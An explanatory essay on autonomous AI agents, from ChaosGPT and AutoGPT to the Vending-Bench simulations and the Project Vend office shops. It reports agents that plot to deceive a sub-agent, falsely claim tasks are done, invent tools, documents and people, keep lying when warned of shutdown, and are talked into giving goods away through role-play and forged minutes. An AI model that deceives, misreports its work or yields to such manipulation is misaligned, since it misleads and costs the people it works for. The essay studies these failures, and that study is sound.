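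Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* reports that ChaosGPT reasoned that it should find the most destructive weapons available and searched Google for them. It learned from a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a hydrogen bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961, and proposed tweeting about it to attract followers interested in such weapons. It then started a sub-agent to do more research. The sub-agent replied that it was focused only on peace, so ChaosGPT wrote a plan to deceive it into ignoring its programming. When the plan failed, ChaosGPT went back to Google. By the time Vice published its article, ChaosGPT's only effect on the world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

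Some of this resembles strategy, since the searches depended on the goal and the agent changed its approach twice after the sub-agent refused. But its actions didn't build on one another. It learned the name of a bomb but got no closer to having one, and it didn't work out what it would do with followers. Shanahan and colleagues' account of role-play fits the run well, since a villain in a story might also look up the biggest bomb and boast about it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* attributed the harmless outcome to a lack of intelligence and means, but still described such agents as a step towards dangerous deployment because they reduce human oversight. The attempt to deceive the sub-agent supports that concern. It was a crude means to an end, and it failed because the sub-agent didn't go along with it.

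### Measured results

*Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) tested AutoGPT on tasks with right answers. In WebShop, a simulated online store with 1.18 million Amazon products, the agent had to buy an item that matched a description, such as a folding storage box in faux leather measuring 60 by 40 by 40 cm. A purchase counted only if the product, its attributes, the chosen options and the price all matched. The agent also played ALFWorld, a text game about household jobs such as heating a mug and putting it on the countertop. The paper compared AutoGPT with smaller models trained to imitate correct examples.

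| Agent | WebShop (50 tasks) | ALFWorld (134 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 24% | 48.5% |
| AutoGPT with Claude | 14% | 8.2% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-3.5 | 12% | 7.5% |
| AutoGPT with Vicuna, a small open model | 0% | 0% |
| Imitation-trained program | 22.7% | 30.6% |

Yang and colleagues concluded that AutoGPT had practical potential. In the household game, GPT-4 did far better than the trained program, even though it had only 35 steps and the program had 50. In the shop, GPT-4 led by less than one purchase in 50, which is too small to mean much, though it again had fewer steps.

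False completions were common with the weaker models. GPT-3.5 treated 87 per cent of its household tasks as complete, but only 8 per cent of those were right. GPT-4 treated 58 per cent as complete, and 63 per cent of those were right. When the trained program failed, it usually ran out of steps instead while repeating a useless action, such as going to the same cabinet dozens of times, so looping isn't unique to large language models.

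The tasks were short and had definite endings, so they were a much easier test than an instruction to increase someone's net worth. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023) came closer to open-ended work. The group behind it, ARC Evals (now METR), wanted to know whether an agent could make money, obtain computing power and copy itself without help. They built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude, and ran each once on twelve tasks. The simplest agent's prompt included an open-ended aim above the task, to "gain and maintain control of as many resources as possible". Overseers intercepted risky actions. They also overwrote refusals, because the study measured the agents' abilities rather than their inclinations.

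The agents completed the task in 9 of the 48 runs and part of it in 3 more. All four agents found a password in a file system. Two made a phone call through an online service, two found the number of valid votes in an Austrian election on Wikipedia, and one listed the BBC's most-read articles. No agent completed any of the eight harder tasks, which included creating a Bitcoin wallet and counting the dogs in a picture.

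The short descriptions in the results mention a loop or repeated mistakes in 11 of the 36 failed runs. The other failures were more varied. One agent made up the names and email addresses of a company's new employees, and in the phone-call task it wrongly concluded that its login details were invalid. Another set out to train its own image-recognition model to count the dogs and invented the training data. The most successful agent, GPT-4-delegate, completed four tasks but also looped the most, in about six of its eight failures. Looping may therefore sometimes mean that an agent kept going where others gave up.

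GPT-4-delegate's longest described run shows how a subtask can drift from the original goal. The agent's task was to use a phishing email to obtain the password of a particular Harvard student, who had agreed to take part. It asked a sub-agent to research the student by name but didn't mention Harvard. The sub-agent researched someone else with the same name, and the main agent wrote a persuasive invitation based on that person's work. It then built an unconvincing copy of the Harvard login page and tried to rent web space for it. More than a hundred actions into the task, it was repeatedly clicking the wrong part of a hosting company's website.

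### How far the loop was to blame

BabyAGI's task list kept growing mostly because of its scaffold, which prompted the model for new tasks after every result, instructed it not to remove any, and had no check for whether the work was done. According to E2B, a company that makes tools for agents, Nakajima later wrote a version in which the model creates tasks only once and then works through them. The list in that version can't keep growing, whichever model is used.

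AutoGPT's scaffold was partly to blame too. Xiao argued that it had too few commands for many of the jobs people gave it. Yang and colleagues got poor results when they only described the tools to the model, and much better ones after adding one to three examples. *AutoGen* (2023), which presented a rival system, also reported difficulty getting AutoGPT to follow the rules of a set of browser tasks.

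But Corin's agent had the user's latest instruction in front of it and still did nothing. A better model would probably have acted on it. Yang and colleagues' results support this, since GPT-4 completed six times as many household tasks as GPT-3.5 with the same scaffold. In another test, they showed the models suggestions from the imitation-trained program, many of them repetitive. GPT-3.5 often followed the repetitive ones, and its success rate fell from 7.5 to 3 per cent. GPT-4 rejected 85 per cent of the suggestions, and its success rate rose slightly, to 51.5 per cent.

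Kinniment and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of how much the model and the scaffold mattered. GPT-4-delegate completed four of the twelve tasks, and every other agent completed one or two. One of these used the same GPT-4 with a simpler scaffold that had no sub-agents or browser. Another used an early version of GPT-4 with nearly the same scaffold, though with a smaller context window. Weakening either the model or the scaffold therefore reduced the number of completed tasks by at least two, but each task was run only once, so both differences could be luck.

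The experimenters also set the models' temperature, which controls how random their word choices are, to zero. At that setting, a model gives similar replies to similar prompts, and one more error message barely changes the prompt. Kinniment and colleagues thought small changes to temperature, training or scaffold might affect the looping, and they did not expect it to improve predictably as models grew.

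This evidence suggests that the agents had no stopping point because of their scaffolds, and that they failed to learn from failed attempts largely because of their models. Each problem made the other worse. With a limit of five attempts, the agent would still have failed, but it would not have looped all night. A stronger model might have found the recipe on the first page it opened.

Both projects have changed since 2023. Nakajima archived the original BabyAGI in September 2024 and reused the name for a newer framework, according to *BabyAGI*, an entry in Ecosyste.ms' index of open-source software. AutoGPT became a platform on which people build and run their own agents. More than 178,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub have bookmarked it, according to Ecosyste.ms' *AutoGPT*.

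## How one false belief derails a long run

The longest run that Kinniment and colleagues described took a little over a hundred actions. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) let agents run a simulated vending machine for up to 2,000 messages, which in one case covered 222 days of trading. The two, who had founded the AI-agent testing company Andon Labs, chose a vending machine because every part of the work is easy, and they wanted to know whether a model could keep doing easy things sensibly for months. Backlund said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, a 2025 podcast interview, that any adult could do it.

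### The simulated machine

The agent began with $500 and paid $2 a day for the machine's location. To get stock, it had to search the web for wholesalers, email them and place an order listing the products, quantities, delivery address and account number to charge. GPT-4o wrote the wholesalers' replies, using real information about those companies. The goods arrived a few days later, and the agent received an email when they were in storage. A sub-agent did the physical jobs, such as moving stock from storage to the machine, collecting cash and changing prices. The suppliers were cooperative, but Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a later version with some adversarial suppliers and failed deliveries.

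For each product, GPT-4o also set a reference price, normal daily sales and a price elasticity, which is the percentage change in sales for each 1 per cent change in price. Suppose 10 cans a day normally sell at $2 and the elasticity is −1.5. A price of $2.20 is 10 per cent above the reference, so sales fall by 15 per cent, to 8.5. The program then adjusted the figure for the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety on offer, and added random noise.

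The scaffold ran the model in a plain agent loop, giving it the latest 30,000 tokens of its history and a scratchpad and two databases for notes. Each tool call moved the clock forward five minutes to five hours, and a separate tool skipped to the next morning. If the model replied without calling a tool, the scaffold sent it the message "Continue on your mission by using your tools." A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's net worth, which included cash, money still in the machine and unsold stock at its wholesale price.

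### Results

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and had one person do the same job through a chat window.

| Agent | Mean net worth | Worst run | Mean items sold | Share of run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 44% |
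| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 | 73% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 89 | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 13% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 104 | 56% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 118 | 16% |

These models are long out of date. In *Reality*, a 2026 Latent Space podcast, Backlund said that newer models survive the full simulated year "all the time". The early runs are still useful because their failures are easy to see, and Backlund and Petersson published long extracts from the logs.

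Sonnet's average was more than two and a half times the human's result, but it made money in only three of its five runs, while o3-mini made money in four. The human comparison is weak because one run can't show how much results vary between people or attempts. The participant thought they would have been very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they tried, which is plausible but only an opinion. They also worked for five hours and reached day 67, so they had less time to sell than many of the models.

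The worst-run column makes some failures look milder than they were. In its worst run, Sonnet sold nothing and still finished with $476, which was more than GPT-4o's average, even though GPT-4o sold an average of 258 items per run. Time advanced only when an agent called a tool, so an agent that gave up and stopped using its tools also stopped paying the fee.

### From a late delivery to the FBI

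Most of the failures followed the same course:

1. The agent orders stock, and the supplier confirms the order with an expected delivery date.
2. On the morning of that date, the agent assumes that the goods have arrived. They may not come until later in the day.
3. It tells the sub-agent to fill the machine, and the sub-agent reports an error because the goods aren't in storage.
4. The agent settles on a wrong explanation, such as a broken system or a dishonest supplier.
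5. It sets to work on that imaginary problem and stops running the machine.

The misread date was a small mistake that the agent could have fixed by waiting until the next morning and checking storage again, at a cost of the $2 fee and perhaps a day's sales. The damage came from the agent's wrong explanation of the problem, which led it to take on a different task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its money. In its worst run, o3-mini looked for someone to resolve the delivery problem and later stopped making valid tool calls.

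The best-known case is Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days. After the restocking failed, the model searched for emergency contacts for a nonexistent support team. It had also misread the rules, thinking that the run would end after ten days without sales rather than ten days without paying the daily fee. It emailed an imaginary executive team and then announced that the business was closing. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that the model wanted to give up and save its remaining money, but the simulation had no way to close a business, so it kept charging the daily fee.

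Because the model had recorded the closure as a fact, it concluded that the charges were theft and emailed the FBI to report an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". When the scaffold prompted it to continue its mission, it replied that the business was dead and that the matter now belonged to law enforcement. It then wrote a mock entry in a crime database and then a notice on behalf of the laws of physics, and its last reply, some 600 messages later, was blank.

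Each step in this run makes some sense if one accepts the step before. A charge on a closed account would be suspicious, and the FBI does take reports of online fraud. The model also got the sums right, with $24 "stolen" and $476 left. But it wrongly assumed that an email announcing the closure had closed the business, and it never checked.

Claude 3.5 Haiku got stuck in a similar way but kept acting. In one run it paid $272.50 for stock, checked storage once before the goods arrived, and wrongly concluded that the supplier had taken the money and sent nothing. It emailed the supplier every day, eventually shortening its notice of legal action from 30 days to one second. After 77 days it demanded $30,926.50, made up of the refund, $154 in daily fees and $30,500 for the destruction of its business. It later told its sub-agent to prepare a "thermonuclear" filing for the small claims court,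 and by day 124 the claim had grown to $54,520.50.

Haiku's threats changed in wording from day to day but not in substance, so the run shows looping as well as derailment. Haiku still handled some details competently, correctly calculating the fees as 77 times $2 and naming a specific form in its court filing. Checking storage again would have been much easier than writing the threats and the filing.

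In a third run, Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered. By message 245 it had written that its business had failed and that it could not go on. More than 700 messages later it was still idle and writing pleas for something to do, such as searching for cat videos or writing a screenplay about a sentient vending machine. Then it began to narrate its own actions as a third-person story. In the story, the agent listlessly opened its inbox and noticed that an email it had seen before was dated after its failed attempt to fill the machine. It concluded that the goods must have arrived since then. The model then had its sub-agent restock the machine and made some sales.

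The agent already had the email that contradicted its belief. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in other kinds of work. They had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of which were answering research questions. In 72 per cent of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. They also describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

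### Whether memory was to blame

Backlund and Petersson checked whether sales stopped because the models' 30,000-token windows had filled up, since an order or a delivery notice could then have dropped out. They compared the day each model's window filled with the day its sales stopped, and across the nine models the correlation was only 0.167, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. On average, Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window was full and o3-mini for 34, while Haiku's sales stopped 24 days before its window filled.

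The correlation is fragile because it is based on nine averages, one of which is an outlier. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25, and its window filled on day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. But even a high correlation wouldn't show that full windows cause sales to stop. An agent that does little each day takes longer to fill its window and to use up its 2,000 messages, so the day its window fills and the day its sales stop both tend to come later.

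The gaps of 34 and 51 days are better evidence, and they count against the idea that growing prompts caused the breakdowns, because a prompt stops growing once the window is full. They are weaker evidence about forgetting, which begins only when the window fills and continues for the rest of the run. If forgetting were the main problem, a larger window should have helped. When Backlund and Petersson tested GPT-4o mini with windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, the agents with more memory did worse. They tested only one small model, with five runs at each setting, so luck may have played a part, but the result doesn't support the idea that a larger window would have saved the business.

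Backlund has since described the problem differently, telling Latent Space that "very filled up context windows" crashing the models was almost the main takeaway and that AI companies were not yet training models for long contexts. His remark is easier to reconcile with the paper if the contents of the window mattered more than the amount of text in it. Once Sonnet had stopped calling tools, only the same reminder and its own replies were added to its window. Petersson has suggested that the repeated reminder may have contributed to the loops. A model that has just read twenty notices of closure is likely to write another, much as Shanahan and colleagues' account of role-play would predict. Haiku's letters fit this too, since each new threat followed a window full of earlier ones.

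A shrinking balance is another possible cause. Petersson described some of the models as "very stressed out" when their balance kept falling, and the $2 fee did set off the report to the FBI. But when Backlund and Petersson removed the fee in runs with GPT-4o mini, sales did not rise. The agent seemed to get stuck skipping to the next day instead of trying to sell anything. Removing the fee gave it no financial reason to stop trying, because a can that costs $1 and sells for $2 earns the same dollar with or without a fee. Raising the fee to $5 did not help either, and all of those runs ended before day 100.

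### The same model in a good run

In its best run, by contrast, Sonnet kept track of how many units of each product were left, how fast they sold and which sold best. In one email it changed an order for Red Bull to 60 units at $1.95 because money was short. It noted that 46 were left and that it sold 6 or 7 on an average day and 8 to 10 a day at weekends. The remaining stock would last about a week and deliveries took a few days, so the order was well timed. Sonnet had worked out from its own sales that demand peaked at weekends, which the human participant never did.

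The agent showed three of the four marks of strategy. It invested by buying stock before it ran out, and it revised an order when cash was tight. It also persisted, following much the same routine throughout the run: check the balance, write up the day, email a supplier when stock was low, send the sub-agent to restock, then ask the sub-agent what it had done. The other models generally didn't follow up on their instructions to the sub-agent, which left them more vulnerable to a failed restocking. Nobody tested the fourth mark, goal sensitivity, because every agent had the same goal.

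A fixed rule for reordering could have produced much of this behaviour. Backlund said that a simple algorithm could run the machine fairly well, and that the harder part was building relationships with suppliers and negotiating prices over time. *AutoVend* (2026), a later test with 20 machines and a shared warehouse, compared five language-model agents with such a rule, and four of them did worse.

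In the best run, stock also piled up because the agent ordered new goods when the machine ran low instead of using what it already had in storage. The run was scored by net worth, which counts unsold stock at its full wholesale price, though a real owner might never sell it. Of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini, only one ended with more than the original $500 in cash, and it was a different Sonnet run. The agent in the best run wrote long daily summaries that it never looked up again, although writing them may have helped it to reason.

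The weaker models' runs often either succeeded or collapsed early. Gemini 1.5 Flash had one good run and four that failed within days without a sale. GPT-4o mini made money twice and failed early three times. The chance timing of the first attempt to restock may have decided which way a run went. If the attempt came after the delivery, the model's context window filled with stock counts and sales figures, making another stock count the likely next entry. The window filled with error messages and appeals for help if the attempt came a few hours too soon. A developer could test this by restarting a run on the morning of the first delivery and changing only the hour at which the goods arrive.

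If this is right, Sonnet's steadiness in its best run is weaker evidence of a lasting aim than it first appears. Sonnet was also steady in the run that ended with it trying to contact the FBI, and the scaffold was prompting it to go back to work.

Bad runs matter to an owner who can run a business only once, and Andon Labs later ranked models by their worst result instead of their average. By the time of the 2025 interview, two newer models, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had made a profit in all five of their runs. Backlund said most models followed one plan to the end, whereas Grok 4 could go back and try something else when a supplier failed to deliver.

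## When customers replace the agent's goal

In the simulated vending machine test, a formula stood in for customers and calculated sales from prices. When Andon Labs moved the test into real offices in 2025, customers could message the agent, and many asked for a lower price or a free gift. The agents often agreed, and pleasing the customer replaced making a profit as their goal.

### A fridge in San Francisco

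Anthropic and Andon Labs ran the first of these shops in Anthropic's San Francisco office. A chart of its finances covers 13 March to 17 April 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money*. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop under the nickname Claudius. Under its prompt, Claudius was the owner, had to generate profits by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could also sell more than snacks and drinks.

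Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change prices at the checkout and talk on Slack with its customers, who were Anthropic employees. Its email tool reached only Andon Labs. People there restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without telling the agent, also posed as the wholesalers.

TIME reported that the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800. AI Weirdness' *When a chatbot runs your store* describes Anthropic's chart as showing a steady fall to $850, a slow recovery to $900 and then a sharp drop to $750. The sharp drop came from sales of cubes of tungsten, a metal about as dense as gold. One employee had asked for a cube as a joke, others joined in, and Claudius ordered about 40. It quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, and sold most of them at a loss. Lewis-Kraus's New Yorker article *What Is Claude?* reports that cube sales on a single day in April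 cut the shop's net worth by 17 per cent. If the shop was worth $900 that morning, it lost about $150, more than half of its loss for the whole trial.

Claudius also lost money on discounts. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes, and others then used the codes to lower prices it had already quoted. Kevin Troy of Anthropic told TIME that appeals to fairness often worked, such as a complaint that a colleague had a code and the customer didn't. Lewis-Kraus writes that some employees made codes up, and that one of them got 100 per cent off. In CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, said a colleague had tricked the agent out of $200 by claiming that it had already promised a discount.

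Claudius also gave Anthropic employees a 25 per cent discount, and one of them pointed out that they made up 99 per cent of its customers. At that discount, a can that costs $1.50 and sells for $2 earns nothing. Claudius replied that this was an excellent point and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It could follow the argument and write a sensible plan, but it seems to have agreed with the critic of discounts for much the same reason it agreed with the people who wanted them.

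Some of Claudius's mistakes had nothing to do with pleasing customers. One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15. Accepting would have pleased the customer and earned about $85, but Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to it had the same drink for free. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account it had invented. These failures seem to reflect competence that was limited to individual tasks. Claudius quickly found two suppliers when someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, but it often failed to combine a request, a supplier and a price into a profitable sale.

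Nor could customers talk it into everything. It refused to sell harmful substances, and it turned down a request for broadswords.

### The blue blazer

On 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

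Claudius then noticed that it was April 1. Its notes recorded a meeting with security, also invented, in which it was told that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. It gave this explanation to the staff and went back to work.

As in the simulated derailments, the agent started from a false belief and invented more falsehoods to defend it. It returned to its task through another fiction, rather like the third-person story that got Gemini 2.0 Flash selling again. Anthropic could not explain what triggered the episode or how the agent recovered, but noted that the set-up was somewhat deceptive, since Claudius was using Slack when its instructions had described email.

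### Fifty thousand dollars of credit

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. Its *Safety Report* (2025) reports six models, more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales, or about $2,000 a machine. No agent had made a meaningful profit, although staff regularly stepped in to help. The company called all of its agents very sycophantic, meaning they went to great lengths to tell people what they wanted to hear and give them what they asked for.

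In its most expensive example, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 held a "Happy Hour" at which everything cost $1. A customer who saw nothing he wanted asked to buy credit for later, and the agent offered him $50 of credit for $1. A second customer, whom the company calls Ben, asked for a thousand of these $50 credits.

| Stage of the deal | Cash from Ben | Credit owed to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's first offer | $1,000 | $1,000 |
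| After Ben corrects the sum | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| After Ben pays with his own credit | $0 | $49,000 |
| After he also spends $13 on Happy Hour orders | $0 | $48,987 |

The first offer was harmless. Ben then asked the agent to do the maths properly, and it correctly calculated that 1,000 × $50 is $50,000 and called the deal an incredible investment. It also agreed when he asked to pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying. On paper, the shop is $49,000 worse off whether he pays in cash or in credit, but paying in credit meant the shop received no cash, which was the agent's whole reason for the deal. In a message to Andon Labs about the Happy Hour, the agent still listed Ben's $1,000 as a "major cash injection".

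In the same message, the agent put the cost of the goods it had promised at about $493,345, against revenue of $40. One order was for a Tesla Cybertruck at $1. The agent wrote the message only after someone asked whether the Happy Hour was financially viable. It ended up cancelling orders, so the huge losses never occurred.

Throughout these conversations, the agent scored each customer out of ten for "Trust" and "Business", because a customer had asked it to include the scores in every message. Ben had full marks for both while he was taking the $50,000. Andon Labs thought the agent focused far more on these scores than on profit. If so, a customer had given it a new goal.

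The company found that it could get agents to pursue profit again by reminding them of that goal and asking them to consider whether their plans were feasible. This suggests that the original goal still influenced them, but they may also have been agreeing with whoever wrote to them last. One could test this by giving the reminder once and seeing how long its effect lasts under new requests for discounts; Claudius's resolution to stop offering discount codes lasted only days.

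### Invented tools and documents

Andon Labs' agents also made false statements to customers. Most looked like honest mistakes, such as getting the status of an order wrong, and the agent apologised when corrected. A few looked deliberate, and the company concluded that in nearly all of those the agent had made something up to please a customer.

Its main example is an agent running on GPT-5. Axel Backlund of Andon Labs asked how it was dealing with Amazon, and it described a script that logged in to the company's account, put the product in a cart and stopped at the last screen for a human to click. It had no such script. When Backlund asked whether it was lying, it said the script ran on a separate server and so didn't appear in its list of tools. He asked for the tool's name, and it gave "amz_cart_stager" and a list of inputs. Finally, he warned that the company might replace the agent's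 model or shut the agent down. The agent offered to stop preparing carts but did not admit that it had never prepared any.

This is weak evidence that the agent wanted to please, because by the end Backlund was asking for the truth, and a confession would have served him better than a list of inputs. The agent may have been continuing a story it had already started, as Shanahan and colleagues' account of role-play would predict.

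A case with GPT-OSS-20B is more convincing because the log includes the agent's reasoning. An Andon Labs employee asked for the latest monthly safety inspection report, which did not exist. The agent noted that it had no file and could not guarantee that a made-up link was real, but reasoned that it should comply as best it could because the user was persistent. It sent a false link and a summary of invented findings, including minor wear on the cabinet hinges.

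The agent gained little from any of the published lies. Andon Labs also looked for power-seeking and found only normal efforts to grow a business, such as trying to reach new markets. It saw no agent collect sensitive information about customers or resist being shut down.

### The newsroom

In November 2025 Anthropic offered a vending machine run by an AI agent to The Wall Street Journal, and its journalist Joanna Stern stocked the shelves. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes how her colleagues bankrupted the agent, which started with $1,000, in three weeks. The first version ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, as the San Francisco shop had, and a human approved its purchases.

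While only a handful of people were in the Slack channel, Claudius refused to order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions" and would not sell cigarettes. After nearly 70 journalists joined, Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent hours and more than 140 messages convincing it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962 in a basement at Moscow State University. Claudius responded by announcing an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", two hours when everything would be free. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, then accused Claudius of breaking a fake company rule and told it to stop charging for goods, so it set every price to zero.

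At about the same time, the agent approved buying a PlayStation 5, some wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red. The newspaper returned the PlayStation and put the loss at hundreds of dollars in its headline.

The second version used the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, could place orders of up to $80 by itself, and had a second agent as its manager. For a while it rejected requests for lower prices. Long then produced two forged documents. The first was a company charter that gave the business a mission of "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's employees, and the second was the minutes of a board meeting that suspended all sales for profit. Claudius warned the manager that the minutes looked fabricated and that this seemed to be a fraud. After the two agents discussed it further, the manager accepted the minutes, and everything was free again.

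Only some of this is goal displacement. An agent that stops charging because it believes the board has told it to is still trying to do what its owner wants, but is mistaken about who the owner is and what the owner has said. At one of Andon Labs' own sites, people also copied an employee's Slack profile and persuaded the agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. The software showed the agent only users' names, and showing it verified identities would have prevented the trick. An official channel for the board's decisions might have kept the forged minutes from fooling the agent. Neither measure would have helped with the Soviet vending machine, because Long didn't need to impersonate anyone.

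### Trained to help whoever is speaking

Anthropic suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant requests. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) compared the company's agents' business decisions to those of "a friend who just wants to be nice".

The usual explanation is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the model learns to agree. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) gives this as a possible reason why agents concede too early when they bargain.

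In an ordinary chat, the assistant works for the person typing, but an agent running a shop works for an owner who is absent from the conversation, and it talks to customers who want to pay less. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, call the absent party the principal and argue that "help whoever you are talking to" is the wrong objective for any agent that has one. In their example, an agent is selling a used car for $15,000, and its principal has privately set a minimum of $12,000. A buyer asks for the lowest price, and the agent reveals it. The buyer then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of $11,500, and the agent accepts, adding that the seller is "pretty motivated". *Loyal Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes flattering a user from giving in to an opponent, because the harm from giving in falls on someone else.

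Li and Shi tested 13 models on conversations of this kind. Nine failed their principal in fewer than 20 per cent of cases. Three failed in more than half, but mostly by refusing the principal's legitimate requests, so chatbot training doesn't always make a model too compliant.

They also note that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly on business skills and on resisting adversarial agents, found that this contributed to dishonesty, and left it out for Opus 4.8. The newer model was more honest, but easier to scam and worse at negotiating. Training can evidently change how readily an agent gives in. It is harder to say whether helpfulness training made Claudius give in so easily in 2025, because nobody ran the same shop with a model that hadn't had that training.

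AI Weirdness offers a version of the role-play account, in which a model follows its instructions only while that is the most likely way for the text to continue, so customers can change its behavior by changing the text. This explains the Soviet vending machine and the blazer better than niceness does, though niceness better explains the fairness discounts. Anthropic and Andon Labs gave The Wall Street Journal another explanation, that the agent's context window may have filled up, making it easier for the agent to lose track of its goals. A conversation of 140 messages is consistent with both explanations, because it would help fill the window and would also give the agent many turns in its new role.

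### Whether the customers were too hostile

Willison, in *Project Vend*, wondered as soon as he read about the set-up whether Anthropic's staff would try to trick the machine, and they did. Andon Labs recorded several attempts a day at every site to fool its agents, and accepted that this made the tests less realistic. Anthropic brought in the journalists because its own staff were losing interest in tricking the agent. These customers had time to spare and risked nothing, since their employers had agreed to let them try and no one was going to ban them from the shop or call the police. The losses are therefore weak evidence of how an agent would do with ordinary customers. Anthropic later found that its improved agent handled good-faith customers much better, although staff who set out to fool it still could.

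But shopkeepers have to withstand their customers, and a shop open to the public can't choose who comes in. Attackers can also succeed just by trying repeatedly. If an agent resists 99 per cent of attempts and faces three a day, the chance that at least one succeeds within 30 days is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60 per cent, assuming that the attempts are independent. An owner should therefore consider how much one success could cost. Requiring a human to approve purchases kept the MacBook trick from costing anything, but the same requirement in the newsroom didn't stop the PlayStation from arriving.

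Many of the losses also involved no trickery. Some customers complained that a colleague got a better price, which is ordinary haggling. Those who offered $100 for Irn-Bru or questioned the staff discount were trying to help the business. The trials had no human shopkeeper in the same Slack channel for comparison. A person might have fallen for the forged minutes, but would probably have stopped answering Long well before the 140th message.

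Newer models resist some kinds of pressure well. Wang (2026), in *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, had nine models estimate figures in a company's accounts on behalf of its auditor. The company's finance chief then called the estimate too high, without giving evidence. The models lowered it in 2 of 371 trials, and the six GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 models never did. When the auditor's boss asked for a higher, more cautious figure, those six raised their estimate in 25 per cent of trials, compared with 4 per cent when nobody disagreed with them.

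Wang concludes that models behave alike where professional rules are explicit and differ where the rules leave room for judgement. Auditing standards explicitly rule out a client's opinion as evidence, but no similar standard covers when a shopkeeper should give a discount. Claudius likewise held firm on cigarettes but gave in on prices. Wang's models faced only one challenge per trial, so the results don't show how they would respond to a reporter who kept pressing them for an afternoon.

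## Whether managers and better tools make a group of agents coherent

A company can carry out a plan that no single employee knows in full, because its managers, records and rules each hold part of it. Claudius had lost money when it ran the San Francisco shop alone. In the second phase of Project Vend, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs tried to give it this kind of organisation by adding better records, fixed procedures, a manager and a specialist colleague. They also gave it newer models. The shop began to make money, but so much changed at once that it is hard to say why.

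### The reorganised shop

Claude Sonnet 4, and later Sonnet 4.5, replaced Sonnet 3.7. As before, Anthropic did not train a model specially for shopkeeping. Claudius received software for tracking customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries, and its stock list now always showed what it had paid for each item. It could check prices and delivery times in a web browser, set itself reminders, and send payment links so that customers paid before it ordered. A human still had to approve its purchases. Its prompt now also required it to research the price and delivery time of any new product a customer asked for before quoting either.

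Andon Labs also split Claudius into parallel branches, one for each Slack conversation. Axel Backlund told Latent Space that a single agent previously had to jump between perhaps ten conversations, each about a different order. Each branch had a context window mostly about its own order. The branches shared some memory, so customers still seemed to be dealing with one shopkeeper.

Two new agents joined Claudius. Seymour Cash, the chief executive, set targets and approved financial decisions, while Clothius designed and ordered custom merchandise. The business also added a second machine in San Francisco and opened in New York and London.

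Anthropic's chart of weekly results shows heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady profits from October, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Clothius's most popular product, an Anthropic-branded stress ball, had a profit margin above 40 per cent, but hats with the shop's own name sold at a loss of about 50 per cent. Clothius even made money on some tungsten cubes, helped by a laser etching machine that Andon Labs had bought.

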